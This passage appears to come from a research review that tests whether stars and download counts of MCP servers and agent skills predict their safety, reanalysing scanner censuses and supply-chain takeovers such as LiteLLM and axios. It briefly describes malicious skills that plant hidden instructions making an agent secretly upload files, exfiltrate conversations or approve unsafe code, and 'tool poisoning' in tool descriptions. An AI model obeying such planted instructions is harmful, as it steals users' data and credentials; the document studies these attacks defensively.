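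PyPI received 13 reports, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million installs a week, more than a hundred times that number. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs fetched the latest version. Most of the rest were protected because the user or program had specified, or "pinned", an older version.

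Even so, the malicious versions of LiteLLM got about three times as many downloads in two and a half hours as some campaigns that used new packages got over years.

| Case | Type | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon credential stealer (*CHASE*) | One malicious package | March 2021 to November 2024 | 37,100 |
| npm campaign (Arghire) | Eight malicious packages | August 2023 to October 2026 | 40,000 |
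| New PyPI malware (*Cutting the Gordian Knot*) | 219 malicious packages | Three months | 39,420 |
| LiteLLM (PyPI) | One hijacked package | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

If LiteLLM had 15 to 20 million installs every week for a year, between one in 6,500 and one in 9,000 of that year's installs were malicious. Even in the year of the takeover, that risk per install was far below the roughly 1.5% for new PyPI projects. Choosing LiteLLM over an unknown package would still have been sensible, although someone who installed it every day would have faced a larger total risk.

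Attackers have also compromised more widely used packages. On March 31, 2026, an attacker hijacked a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to make web requests. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attack lasted roughly three hours, and that axios had over 100 million weekly downloads and 174,000 other packages depending on it. According to United Nations University, the attacker added one malicious dependency and left axios's own source code unchanged. Anyone who read only that source code would have found nothing wrong. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that a self-spreading program called ChainDrop got into more than 400 npm packages, with a combined two billion monthly installs, in August 2026.

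### What should carry over to agent extensions

The danger of takeovers should carry over most directly to agent extensions, since users' approval of a skill still applies after its text changes. The damage depends on how updates reach users. If an agent fetches the latest version of an MCP server from npm each time it starts, a malicious release could reach many users within hours, as LiteLLM's did. It would spread more slowly if users had to update the extension by hand.

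PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. This would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and axios, though it can delay urgent security fixes. The setting relies on a version's age, which popularity counts don't show.

New malware may be less obscure in skill registries than in package registries. Malicious packages stay obscure partly because they are removed quickly. On PyPI, for example, warnings from trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine. A young registry with fewer moderators may be closer to the package registries of 2015 to 2019, when half of the known malicious packages stayed up for more than two months before anyone publicly reported them. In that time, a malicious skill that did something useful could gather many installs. Developers also often install a package by typing a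 name they already know, while people who browse a skill registry choose from a ranked list, which gives attackers more reason to inflate their counts.

In this respect, skills are more like browser extensions, whose users also choose from a store page and judge the product by whether it works. Extensions for code editors such as VS Code may be even closer, since they can generally read and change the same files as the developer. The Chrome data are therefore a reason not to assume that malicious skills will be unpopular. Chrome users could also see which permissions an extension requested, and Chrome enforces those limits, whereas agents don't have to enforce the list of tools in a skill.

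The number of people behind each count will also differ between packages and agent extensions. Much of a large package's traffic comes from automated builds and other packages that depend on it. In the 2020 study of package managers, adding the downloads of dependent packages raised the total for four hijacked packages from 776 million to about 3.5 billion. A skill made up mainly of instructions has few or no dependents, so its takeover would spread less far. An MCP server built on npm or PyPI packages can still receive malware through them, even if the server itself has few users.

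Uneven scrutiny will affect any comparison of agent extensions based on reported vulnerabilities. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by running the same scanner on every extension. They would still need to adjust for size, because a larger program has more code in which a scanner can find flaws, and popular programs may well be larger.

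## Star counts and code weaknesses in MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan's September 2026 census of the official MCP Registry, ran the same scanner on every server with available code and adjusted for size. This avoids much of the uneven scrutiny that distorts counts of reported vulnerabilities. Across the whole registry, stars had almost no correlation with weaknesses, although the most-starred tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest.

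In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 17,190 pointed to a usable GitHub repository. Some of those repositories had disappeared or held no suitable files, which left 14,353 servers to scan. The scanner read at most 40 source and configuration files per repository. Kraishan measured popularity by the repositories' GitHub stars, and the median server had one star.

### What the scanner measured

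The scanner searched for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. To measure its accuracy, Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand: 42 warnings from each of the seven classes that produced any, and 120 files without a warning.

| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network access without authentication | High | 1,373 | 71% |
| Command or code injection | High | 152 | 17% |
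| Passing a caller's credential to another service | High | 98 | 79% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool's description ("tool poisoning") | High | 0 | – |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | Medium | 191 | 71% |
| Over-broad permissions | Medium | 127 | 24% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 99 | 38% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | Low | 425 | 93% |

Of the 294 warnings checked, 165 were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. That figure gives every class equal weight. Precision was probably closer to two-thirds for high-severity warnings across the registry, because most of them concerned open network access. The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for at least one high-severity weakness, and Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% actually had one. Only 2 of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem. One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows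 how often a second reader would have disagreed. Rule-based scanners can do much worse. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) could reproduce only 19% of the flaws that Semgrep, one such scanner, reported in 100 MCP servers.

About 86% of the servers with a high-severity warning had one for open network access. Typically, the program accepted connections from any machine on the network, let any website send it requests, or had its authentication switched off. By contrast, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, and 27 of those vulnerabilities were command injections, which let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. In the census, injection warnings were rare and mostly wrong, so its results on popularity mainly concern network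 settings.

The census measured weaknesses, not malice. It found no overt tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, which puts the likely maximum at about four. But its patterns would miss disguised instructions. Kraishan also scanned the code on GitHub, which can differ from the package that users install. The census omits the 7,290 servers without available code, and developers who want to hide something have good reason not to publish theirs.

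### A null correlation and a protective regression

The Spearman correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008, which chance alone could easily produce. It was 0.010 when severe weaknesses were given more weight. Many servers have zero stars, which limits how negative the correlation can be, but a strong relationship would still have been visible. The correlation would be about −0.4 if every flagged server had zero stars.

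Kraishan also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a high-severity finding vary with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Its main part can be written as

odds ∝ 0.78^ln(1 + stars) × 1.94^ln(1 + files) × 1.38^ln(1 + age).

The full model also includes whether the project is maintained, archived and licensed. Of these, only archiving had a clear effect, raising the odds by about half.

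The first factor is 0.78⁰, or 1, for a server without stars. It falls to 0.55 with 10 stars and 0.32 with 100. For a server with 1,000 stars, ln(1,001) is about 6.9, and 0.78 to that power is about 0.18, so its odds are about a fifth of those of a zero-star server of equal size and age. The confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.75 to 0.82, which gives a range of 0.14 to 0.25 for the 1,000-star server.

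But popular servers are usually larger. Suppose the 1,000-star server has five times as many files as the zero-star one and is ten times as old. Its size multiplies the odds of a high-severity finding by about 2.9, and its age multiplies them by about 2.1. Multiplying these by the 0.18 for stars gives about 1.1, so the popular server is slightly more likely to have such a finding. If these effects offset each other across the registry, the raw correlation will be close to zero even though stars predict fewer weaknesses among comparable servers.

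The correlation and the regression also weigh stars differently. Half the servers have no stars, so going from zero to one moves a server up thousands of places in a ranking, while going from 100 to 1,000 moves it up far fewer. The regression gives more weight to the second increase, so an advantage confined to the most popular servers would affect it more than the correlation. The correlation also counts findings of every severity, unlike the regression.

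Kraishan concludes that popularity offers "only weak protection". This understates the result for two servers of the same size and age, because an 82% reduction in the odds is large. It is a fairer description for someone choosing from the whole registry, who installs all of a server's files and whose risk is therefore not adjusted for size. "Protection" also suggests that popularity makes servers safer, which the study cannot establish. Skilled developers may simply write safer code and attract more stars. All six characteristics together also predict little. The model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.05.

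The 40-file limit may make popular servers look safer than they are. The regression appears to count only the files the scanner received, so it would treat a project with 4,000 files as the same size as one with 40. The scanner would miss more of the larger project's weaknesses, and the larger project probably has more stars. Kraishan calls the limit conservative, which is right for the overall percentages but not necessarily for a comparison by popularity.

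### The zero-star tie problem

Kraishan also divided the servers into ten groups by star count. High-severity findings peaked at 18.6% in the second-lowest group, fell in the middle, rose again in the eighth and ninth groups, and were lowest in the top group, at 7.5%. The idea that moderately visible servers escape review is based on the peak in the second-lowest group.

The peak cannot support this idea if the groups are of equal size. Each group would contain 1,435 servers, and 7,156 servers had zero stars, so zero-star servers would fill the four lowest groups and all but about 20 places in the fifth. The servers in the second group would therefore be no more visible than those in the first.

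Kraishan does not explain how the ties were divided, but the group sizes can be estimated from the published confidence intervals, which get narrower as groups grow. The intervals imply roughly 1,400 servers in each of the lowest, second-lowest and top groups. If all the zero-star servers had stayed together, the lowest group would have had about 7,000. Servers with the same star count therefore seem to have been placed in different groups.

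The odds ratio of 0.68 between the top and bottom groups implies that about 10.7% of servers in the lowest group had a high-severity finding. The gap between that and 18.6% is about six times its standard error, so dividing the tied servers at random would almost never produce it. Their order must have been related to their weaknesses. For example, an alphabetical list would keep one publisher's servers together, and if they shared a flaw, they could raise the figure for a single group. Some servers do share code, since the 14,353 servers came from 13,051 repositories. Whatever its cause, the peak is not evidence that slightly popular servers are the riskiest.

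The ties also affect the comparison between the most and least popular servers. Replacing the lowest group with the second-lowest would change the odds ratio from 0.68 to about 0.36, even though the servers in both groups have zero stars. Comparing the top tenth with all other servers avoids this problem. Based on the overall total, about 11.5% of the others had a high-severity finding, compared with 7.5% of the top tenth. The odds ratio is therefore about 0.62 (confidence interval roughly 0.51 to 0.76).

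A user who picks from the top tenth by stars would encounter about four fewer flagged servers in every hundred. That is a real advantage, but the scanner's warnings are unverified, and its precision may differ between popular and obscure servers. Below the top tenth, the published figures give no reason to prefer a server with more stars.

About 108 servers in the most popular tenth had a high-severity finding, compared with about 1,490 among the rest. The popular ones would still account for most of the affected installations if they averaged more than 14 times as many users. The census did not count users, but a gap that large is plausible because the median server had one star.

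Servers in other catalogues are also concentrated at low star counts. According to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), earlier researchers found that most projects listed on mcp.so, a large MCP directory, had fewer than ten stars. Another team used ten stars as a cut-off to exclude toy projects. A cut-off removes most ties in star count, but it also removes the obscure servers that a study of popularity needs for comparison. Keeping all zero-star servers in one group and dividing the rest by star count would solve the problem of ties without excluding obscure servers.

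### Silent changes between versions

Weaknesses were more strongly associated with whether a server's listing changed between versions, which the registry already records, than with stars. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the listing kept its identifiers while its meaning or destination changed.

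Among the 6,699 of these servers with scanned code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Servers outside the top tenth by stars had about 1.6 times the odds of those inside it. Neither figure is adjusted for size or age, and older servers have had more opportunities to change. Kraishan suggests that both silent changes and weaknesses result from careless development.

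A silent change is rarely alarming in itself. Most affected servers had only rewritten their description, and even correcting a typo would count. A move to a different network host under the same name is more serious, and 370 servers (4.2%) had made one. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed the server.

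Other changes do not appear in the registry. None of its 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, the names and descriptions an agent uses to learn what each tool does. A developer can therefore change a tool's behaviour without changing the listing. At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first version, so a review at installation can soon be out of date.

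The way a server communicates also predicted high-severity findings better than stars did. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, an outdated method of connecting over the internet, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 9.3% of servers that declared no remote address. Part of this gap is built into the measurement, because a program that never accepts network connections can't be flagged for leaving them open.

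### Popular servers use more sensitive functions

Figures from an earlier study suggest that popular servers behave less cautiously than obscure ones, although the study concluded the opposite. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers for sensitive operations, such as running system commands, reading or writing files, and making network connections. They reported that servers with 0 to 10 stars made 1,837 sensitive calls, far more than any other group, and inferred that obscure servers are more aggressive.

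The 1,837 is almost certainly a number of servers, because its column adds up to 2,562, the size of the whole sample. The columns for each type of operation also add up to the numbers of affected servers that Li and colleagues report elsewhere. Obscure servers dominate the totals because there are so many of them. Dividing each count by the size of its group gives the following percentages.

| GitHub stars | Servers | System operations | File operations | Network operations |
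|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% | 59% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% | 48% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% | 47% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 62% | 68% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Servers with more stars are more likely to use system and file operations, but network use shows no steady trend. Only 57 servers had more than 1,000 stars, so the figures for the top two groups are imprecise. These operations indicate exposure rather than flaws, and the percentages are not adjusted for program size.

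Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) nevertheless repeat the original conclusion in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, presenting it as a finding about "low-download plugins", although the earlier study recorded stars, not downloads. Their data suggest another reason for care when comparing obscure and popular servers. They discarded more than half of the 16,950 server entries they collected because these were placeholders, inactive copies or otherwise of little value. A scanner finds little to flag in an almost empty project, so such projects can make the obscure group look safer even though users would have no reason to install them.

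### Flaws in well-starred servers

Several studies examined popular servers without comparing them with obscure ones. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) analysed 222 Python servers with between 101 and 38,167 stars. Their tools flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Kraishan's census flagged 15.2% of servers across the registry, but this gap does not show that popular servers are worse, because Kumar and colleagues combined several analysers and found 51 classes of weakness, many of which Kraishan did not check for.

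Confirmed attacks are better evidence that servers with many stars can still have serious flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes an automated search of 39,884 server repositories that found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities and demonstrated each with a working attack. One was a command injection in bytebot, which had about 11,000 stars. Another let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder in PromptX, which had 3,700 stars. The published examples also include servers with fewer than 200 stars, but without vulnerability rates for each star range, they don't show whether servers with more stars are safer.

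Shi and colleagues studied what happened after someone reported a flaw. The reports came from the US National Vulnerability Database and the GitHub pages of 100 highly starred servers, so popular projects are probably overrepresented. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 vulnerabilities as a high priority. Fixes took 37 days on average, and unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Of the 41 fixes they examined, 4 left the server exploitable. Having many people look at the code may have helped to find these flaws, but users often remained at risk for weeks afterwards.

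## Stars and downloads against malice and exposure in agent skills

Popular agent skills tend to have more exposure than obscure ones. Skills with more downloads on ClawHub show fewer signs of malice, but skills with more stars on skillsmp do not.

Between July 28 and August 25, 2026, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings for *Beyond Maliciousness*, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, and scored each separately for malice and exposure. They sampled skillsmp by repository stars and ClawHub by downloads. They left out the most and least popular skills because they believed that the most popular already get enough scrutiny and that skills nobody installs pose no danger.

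Their results therefore describe the middle of each registry and probably understate any difference that popularity makes. In Kraishan's census of MCP servers, for example, only the most-starred tenth did better than the rest.

### Scoring intent and exposure

An AI model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and recorded its findings. Each finding counted towards either "threat" or "risk". An AI agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, and another model judged the records of most runs.

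Threat means evidence of malicious intent. Listings with a threat score of at least 0.50 were labeled "suspicious", and those with at least 0.70 were labeled "malicious". Together, the two labels covered 338 listings (5.4%). To compare threats by popularity, Pandey and colleagues used a slightly broader group of 345 listings with any sign of a threat.

In this study, risk means exposure, scored from 0 to 10. The score depends on what a skill can reach, such as files, credentials or the network, and on features that extend its reach, such as autonomy and memory. A listing "carries risk" if its exposure is at least medium or if the first model recorded a risk finding. This applied to 3,089 listings (49%).

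The threat labels are uncertain. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 16% of the verdicts changed. They also read 140 randomly chosen listings labeled benign in full and found no missed threats, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 2.1%, or some 125 missed threats among the 5,971 listings labeled benign.

Pandey's team had not finished checking the flagged listings, so the number of false alarms is unknown. About a third of the listings with a threat signal were offensive security tools, which both attackers and professional testers use. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a similar problem in a scan of 138,133 skills, where the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools. Three of the five people on Pandey's team work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

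### More popular skills can do more

Pandey and colleagues published percentages for each band. The counts in this table are reconstructed from them.

| Registry and band | Listings | Carrying risk | With a threat signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp, fewest stars | 1,234 | 438 (35.5%) | 72 (5.8%) |
| skillsmp, middle | 1,180 | 448 (38.0%) | 87 (7.4%) |
| skillsmp, most stars | 1,533 | 653 (42.6%) | 101 (6.6%) |
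| ClawHub, fewest downloads | 1,272 | 794 (62.4%) | 58 or 59 (4.6%) |
| ClawHub, middle | 517 | 354 (68.5%) | 15 (2.9%) |
| ClawHub, most downloads | 500 | 348 (69.6%) | 10 (2.0%) |

The paper gives the sizes of the three ClawHub download bands but not their order. The totals show that the band of 1,272 listings must be the least downloaded. Across ClawHub, 1,550 listings carried risk. Reversing the order would put 1,551 risky listings in the three bands, one more than the total. The order shown here puts 1,496 in them, which leaves 54 among the 73 listings that had no download figure.

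The threat counts support the same conclusion. ClawHub had 85 listings with a threat signal, and the order in the table leaves one or two of them among the 73. The reverse order would leave 22, a rate of 30%, far higher than in any band.

On both sites, the share of listings that carry risk rises with popularity. The odds that a listing carries risk are higher in the most popular band than in the least popular one, by a factor of 1.35 on skillsmp (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.57) and 1.38 on ClawHub (1.10 to 1.72).

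The likely reason is that useful skills often need more access. A skill that contains only a writing guide needs almost none. Of the listings, 3,128 scored zero for exposure, including many guides and reference texts. Pandey and colleagues contrast a writing guide with a hypothetical skill that uploads reports, which has to run a script, read the report, fetch an access token and contact an outside service. None of this is malicious, but the same abilities together would be enough to steal a file.

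The increase may occur because the popular bands contain fewer text-only skills. It does not show that a popular skill has more exposure than an obscure one that does the same job. Someone who needs to upload reports can't avoid the exposure by choosing an unpopular uploader.

High exposure is also much more common than apparent malice. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81%) had a benign verdict. Users can rarely judge exposure from the listing. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header named any tools the agent could use without asking, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do.

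### Fewer threats among the most downloaded skills

Stars did not predict threats on skillsmp, where the odds ratio between the most and least starred bands was 1.14 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). On ClawHub, the odds of a threat signal in the most downloaded band were less than half those in the least downloaded band, with an odds ratio of 0.42 (0.21 to 0.83).

Pandey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "popularity does not screen threat". They argue that ClawHub's figures show a difference between the highest and lowest download bands but no trend, because neither pair of neighbouring bands differs clearly. This is too strict, because two small decreases can be convincing together even if neither is convincing alone. The Cochran–Armitage test, a standard trend test that uses all three bands at once, gives a p-value of about 0.005 on the reconstructed counts. This means that if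 downloads and threats were unrelated, a trend at least this strong would appear in about one sample in 200.

That calculation treats every listing as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. One publisher may upload several similar skills that all fall in the same band. If this doubled the variance, the confidence interval for the odds ratio would widen to about 0.16 to 1.10 and include 1, which would mean no difference. The decrease on ClawHub is therefore moderate evidence that downloads carry some information about malice.

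Among ClawHub listings that carry risk, about 7% of the least downloaded had a threat signal, compared with 4% in the middle band and 3% of the most downloaded. As in the earlier invented table, extra false alarms among popular skills could hide part of the benefit of popularity, since every listing with a suspicious or malicious verdict had at least medium exposure. But offensive security tools may attract fewer downloads than everyday skills, which would produce a decrease that has little to do with malice.

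The two sites may differ because ClawHub counts downloads of the skill itself, while the stars on skillsmp are for whole repositories.

A ClawHub user who chose from the most downloaded band instead of the least downloaded would avoid between two and three flagged skills in every hundred. This advantage is modest, and a high download count does not show that a particular skill is safe, since 10 of the 500 most downloaded were flagged.

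*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.9% of all downloads, so these skills averaged about eight times as many downloads as the rest. Suppose that skills in the top tenth are 0.43 times as likely to be malicious as the others, which is the ratio between Pandey's highest and lowest bands. If malicious skills get as many downloads as harmless ones of similar rank, the top tenth would account for about 28% of downloads of malicious skills.

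Less popular skills would then cause most of the harm, unlike in the earlier invented registry, where popular extensions had a hundred times as many users. A single malicious skill with an exceptional number of downloads could shift most of the harm back to popular skills.

### Why starred repositories contain more flagged skills

Counting repositories instead of skills can make popularity look dangerous. In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 unique skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, GitHub and a smaller catalogue called SkillsDirectory. They compared scanner verdicts with popularity for 62,219 skills on skills.sh. They counted a skill as flagged if at least one scanner flagged it, and a repository as flagged if it contained at least one flagged skill.

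| skills.sh | Skills | Skills flagged | Repositories | Repositories flagged | Skills per repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62,219 | 19.3% | 8,451 | 45.9% | 7.4 |
| Repositories with over 1,000 stars | 7,725 | 21.4% | 528 | 50.8% | 14.6 |

Popular repositories hold about twice as many skills, so they have more chances to contain a flagged one. If scanners flag each skill independently with probability *p*, a repository with *k* skills has a probability of

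1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

of containing at least one flagged skill. With *p* at 20%, that is 20% for a single skill, 49% for three and 99% for twenty.

An invented example shows that repository size alone can produce the gap in the table. Scanners flag 20% of skills, regardless of stars. Two-thirds of ordinary repositories hold one skill and the rest hold 20, an average of 7.3. About 46% of ordinary repositories contain a flagged skill. Among popular repositories, 60% hold one skill and the rest hold 35, an average of 14.6. About 52% of popular repositories contain a flagged skill, although each of their skills is no more likely to be flagged than one in an ordinary repository.

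The same effect applies to authors. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), a study of ClawHub, found that among the 15 authors with the largest number of risky skills, that number closely followed how many skills they had published. The rate per skill is the relevant measure for someone who installs one skill, although someone who installs every skill in a repository does face the higher combined risk.

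The per-skill results resemble Pandey's. Skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars had slightly higher odds of being flagged than other skills (odds ratio 1.16). Skills with more than 1,000 installs had somewhat lower odds (0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.98). Scanners flagged 16.2% of these heavily installed skills, compared with 19.3% of all skills. The confidence interval is too narrow if several of these skills share a repository. A flag from one scanner is also weak evidence of malice.

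### Checking the surrounding repository

Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether a repository's other contents could explain its flagged skills. They started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository containing it. Both Cisco's skill scanner and their own analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.3, had rated these skills as dangerous. They sampled 3,000 pairs and could download the repositories for 2,887.

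A language model compared each skill with the repository's code and documentation. A separate score covered the repository's age, activity, size and popularity. The comparison counted for 70% of the combined score and the separate score for 30%.

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained in a repository that looked suspicious and was not a security tool. This is strong evidence that scanners often raise false alarms when they read a skill in isolation. Some of the other 2,872 skills may still be unsafe, because a malicious skill can be part of an otherwise harmless repository.

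*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that was 98.3% identical to a legitimate one. Its author had added three lines telling the agent to run a script that secretly uploaded the user's files. A check of whether the skill suits its surroundings could easily miss such a change.

Two researchers manually checked the method on only 18 repositories and judged them all benign. Even if they were right about every one, up to about 15% of such repositories could still be malicious. The test also left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding GitHub repository.

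Of the 1,431 repositories in the flagged sample, 43.4% had no stars and 47.6% were smaller than 2 megabytes. A random set of 1,500 skill repositories looked much the same, so these figures do not link obscurity with malice. Holzbauer and colleagues also state that no repository in the flagged sample had more than 100 stars. This is hard to reconcile with their other data, in which 268 of the 3,878 flagged repositories on skills.sh had more than 1,000. The star data for the sample may have been incomplete or capped.

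The combined score can't show whether popularity predicts safety, because it already includes stars and forks (copies made by other users) as evidence of credibility. The part of the score that includes them averaged 41.1 for the 15 suspicious cases, barely below the average of 42.9 for the whole sample.

The study did find one way that popularity directly protects users. When a GitHub user changes their username, someone else may be able to claim the old name and recreate a repository that a skill catalogue still links to. GitHub prevents this once a repository has had enough downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories, used by 121 skills, that an attacker could still have taken over. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032.

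### Other comparisons by popularity

An earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), found a vulnerability rate of 35.2% in repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% in the others. It suggests that community scrutiny offers some protection. The data are from December 2025, when skills were about two months old.

Both figures are higher than the 26.1% found across all 31,132 skills in the study, so they must come from a smaller, riskier subset, whose size the paper does not state with them. The paper also does not adjust them for a skill's size or for whether it contains scripts, each of which roughly doubled the odds of a problem. About half of the flagged skills in the full dataset had only minor weaknesses, such as dependencies without a fixed version, so the comparison is better evidence about careless development than about malice.

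*SkillProbe* (2026) found that skills with more downloads were no safer. It used an AI auditor to check the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026, and 30.4% broke at least one security rule. It also divided the skills into 25 groups of 100 by download rank, and the share that broke a rule was between about 20% and 35% in every group. The paper concluded that this result "decisively refutes" the idea that popularity equals security.

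The data don't support such a strong conclusion. ClawHub had about 18,400 skills at the time, and the study covered only the top 14%, so it couldn't compare popular skills with obscure ones. It shows that download rank made little difference within that group. The rule violations also included undeclared abilities, which indicate exposure more than malice. The auditor could reject a skill for critical flaws, but it apparently rejected none of the 2,500, because the published shares of the other verdicts add up to the whole sample.

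### Confirmed malicious skills

Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer than Pandey's threat signals. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. The confirmed rate on skillsmp was 0.19%, while 6.6% of listings in Pandey's sample had a threat signal. Liu and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because some skills may not show malicious behavior during a short test. Even so, the gap suggests that many threat signals do not correspond to attacks.

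*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub in April 2026 (0.95%). Two publishers were responsible for 552 of them. In Guo, Jia and colleagues' *MalSkillBench* (2026), two accounts published 81% of 703 malicious ClawHub skills, and a single actor was responsible for 54% of Liu's cases. The average popularity of malicious skills would therefore mostly reflect how a few attackers operate. A publisher who uploads hundreds of near-copies may have many obscure listings and reach fewer people than one who promotes a single skill.

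Removals also affect the comparison. By July 15, 2026, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable on ClawHub. Pandey's scan began two weeks later, so it could measure only the skills left after the cleanup and any new ones. If ClawHub's moderators concentrate on popular skills, the low threat rate in the top band may partly result from their removals. Users would still benefit, but only while the moderation continued.

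Some research datasets can't be used to test whether popularity predicts safety, because the researchers took their harmless examples from the most popular skills. That selection would make popularity appear to predict safety. *MalSkillBench* uses the 4,000 most downloaded ClawHub skills as its harmless examples because they had passed the registry's screening. *From Instructions to Exploits* also draws its harmless group from the most installed skills, though its researchers checked each one by hand.

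Harmful skills can attract users. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a backup skill with 2,847 downloads that secretly sent access keys and login details to an outside server. It also describes a code-review skill with 312 stars that contained hidden instructions to approve certain unsafe code and send the user's conversations elsewhere. The researchers chose these cases partly because the skills had reached users, so the cases don't show how often popular skills are malicious.

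## What download counts, stars and scanner verdicts record

Studies that compare popularity with safety check download or star counts against safety verdicts, usually from automated scanners. A count can rise without anyone running the extension, and a scanner may flag a legitimate skill that needs a password to work. These errors can make popularity and safety appear more or less closely related than they are.

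### Why people star a repository

In March 2017, Borges and Valente emailed the most recent available person to star each of 4,370 popular GitHub repositories and asked why they had starred it (*What's in a GitHub Star?*, 2018). Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again, 36.7% had used it and 4.6% were following a recommendation. Many gave more than one reason.

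The question was open-ended, so some people may have used the software without mentioning it. Still, many stars come from people who haven't tried the software, and none of the common reasons involved reading the code or checking its safety. The survey covered only repositories with at least 1,596 stars, and people may star small projects for different reasons. Shen and colleagues mention that people also star projects to show approval to their followers or to support a maintainer.

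Publicity also affects star counts. In earlier work, Borges and Valente found that repositories tend to gain more stars just after their release, when nobody has used the software for long. They consider promotion on social media a key factor, and warn that choosing by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones. Even so, 73% of survey respondents said they consider stars before using or contributing to a project.

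Stars are also a poor record of bad experiences. GitHub's API lists current stars but not withdrawn ones, according to Shen and colleagues. If a user stars a skill, discovers that it steals passwords and removes the star, a researcher who collects the list later will see neither the star nor its removal.

### What a download counts

A package's download count can be higher or lower than its number of users. According to npm, a mirror (a server that copies the registry) usually fetches each version of a package once, so a package with 50 versions gets about 50 downloads from every mirror. Build machines that start from scratch each time may also fetch the same package on every run. But a person who reinstalls a package usually gets it from a copy on their own computer, which adds nothing to the count.

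Automated traffic distorts download counts most for obscure packages. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of npm and PyPI packages with misleading names, found that most packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week. If robots fetched every package 300 times a week, a package that people fetched 20 times would show 320 downloads, and one that people fetched 200 times would show 500. The second would look 1.6 times as popular as the first, although people fetched it 10 times as often. If frequent releases brought the first package another 200 robot downloads, it would rank above the second.

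PyPI's public logs record which program made each download, so Shen and colleagues could exclude known mirrors, but a build machine that runs the same installer as a person would look the same in the logs. Hugging Face warns that its standard download figures include repeat downloads by the same user.

According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation, ClawHub counts repeat downloads from the same account, or from the same internet address for anonymous visitors, at most once an hour. A server that fetched a skill every hour would therefore add 168 downloads a week, compared with 7 under a daily limit. But 50 anonymous colleagues who shared an internet address would add only one download if they all fetched the skill within the same hour. Agents that install skills by themselves also add downloads that no person chose, and a download does not show that anyone ran the skill.

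Installs are closer to actual use, but many go uncounted. For example, ClawHub discards install reports for skills from skills.sh, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry* page.

The meaning of ClawHub's "current installs" has changed too. According to an older version of OpenClaw's documentation, the count excluded users who had removed a skill and installs in folders that had sent no report for 120 days. Now users stay in the count until they delete their data. Newer figures are therefore not comparable with older ones, because they include people who have since removed the skill.

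### Downloads and feedback on ClawHub

*After the Party*, by Xiong and Zhang, uses three snapshots of ClawHub, taken on March 20, June 22 and July 14, 2026. The number of listings almost doubled between the first two, from 33,399 to 65,175.

By June, these listings had 62.3 million downloads in total, with a median of 515 per listing. The top 1% of skills received 21.4% of all downloads and the top 10% received 46.9%, while the bottom half received 18.8%.

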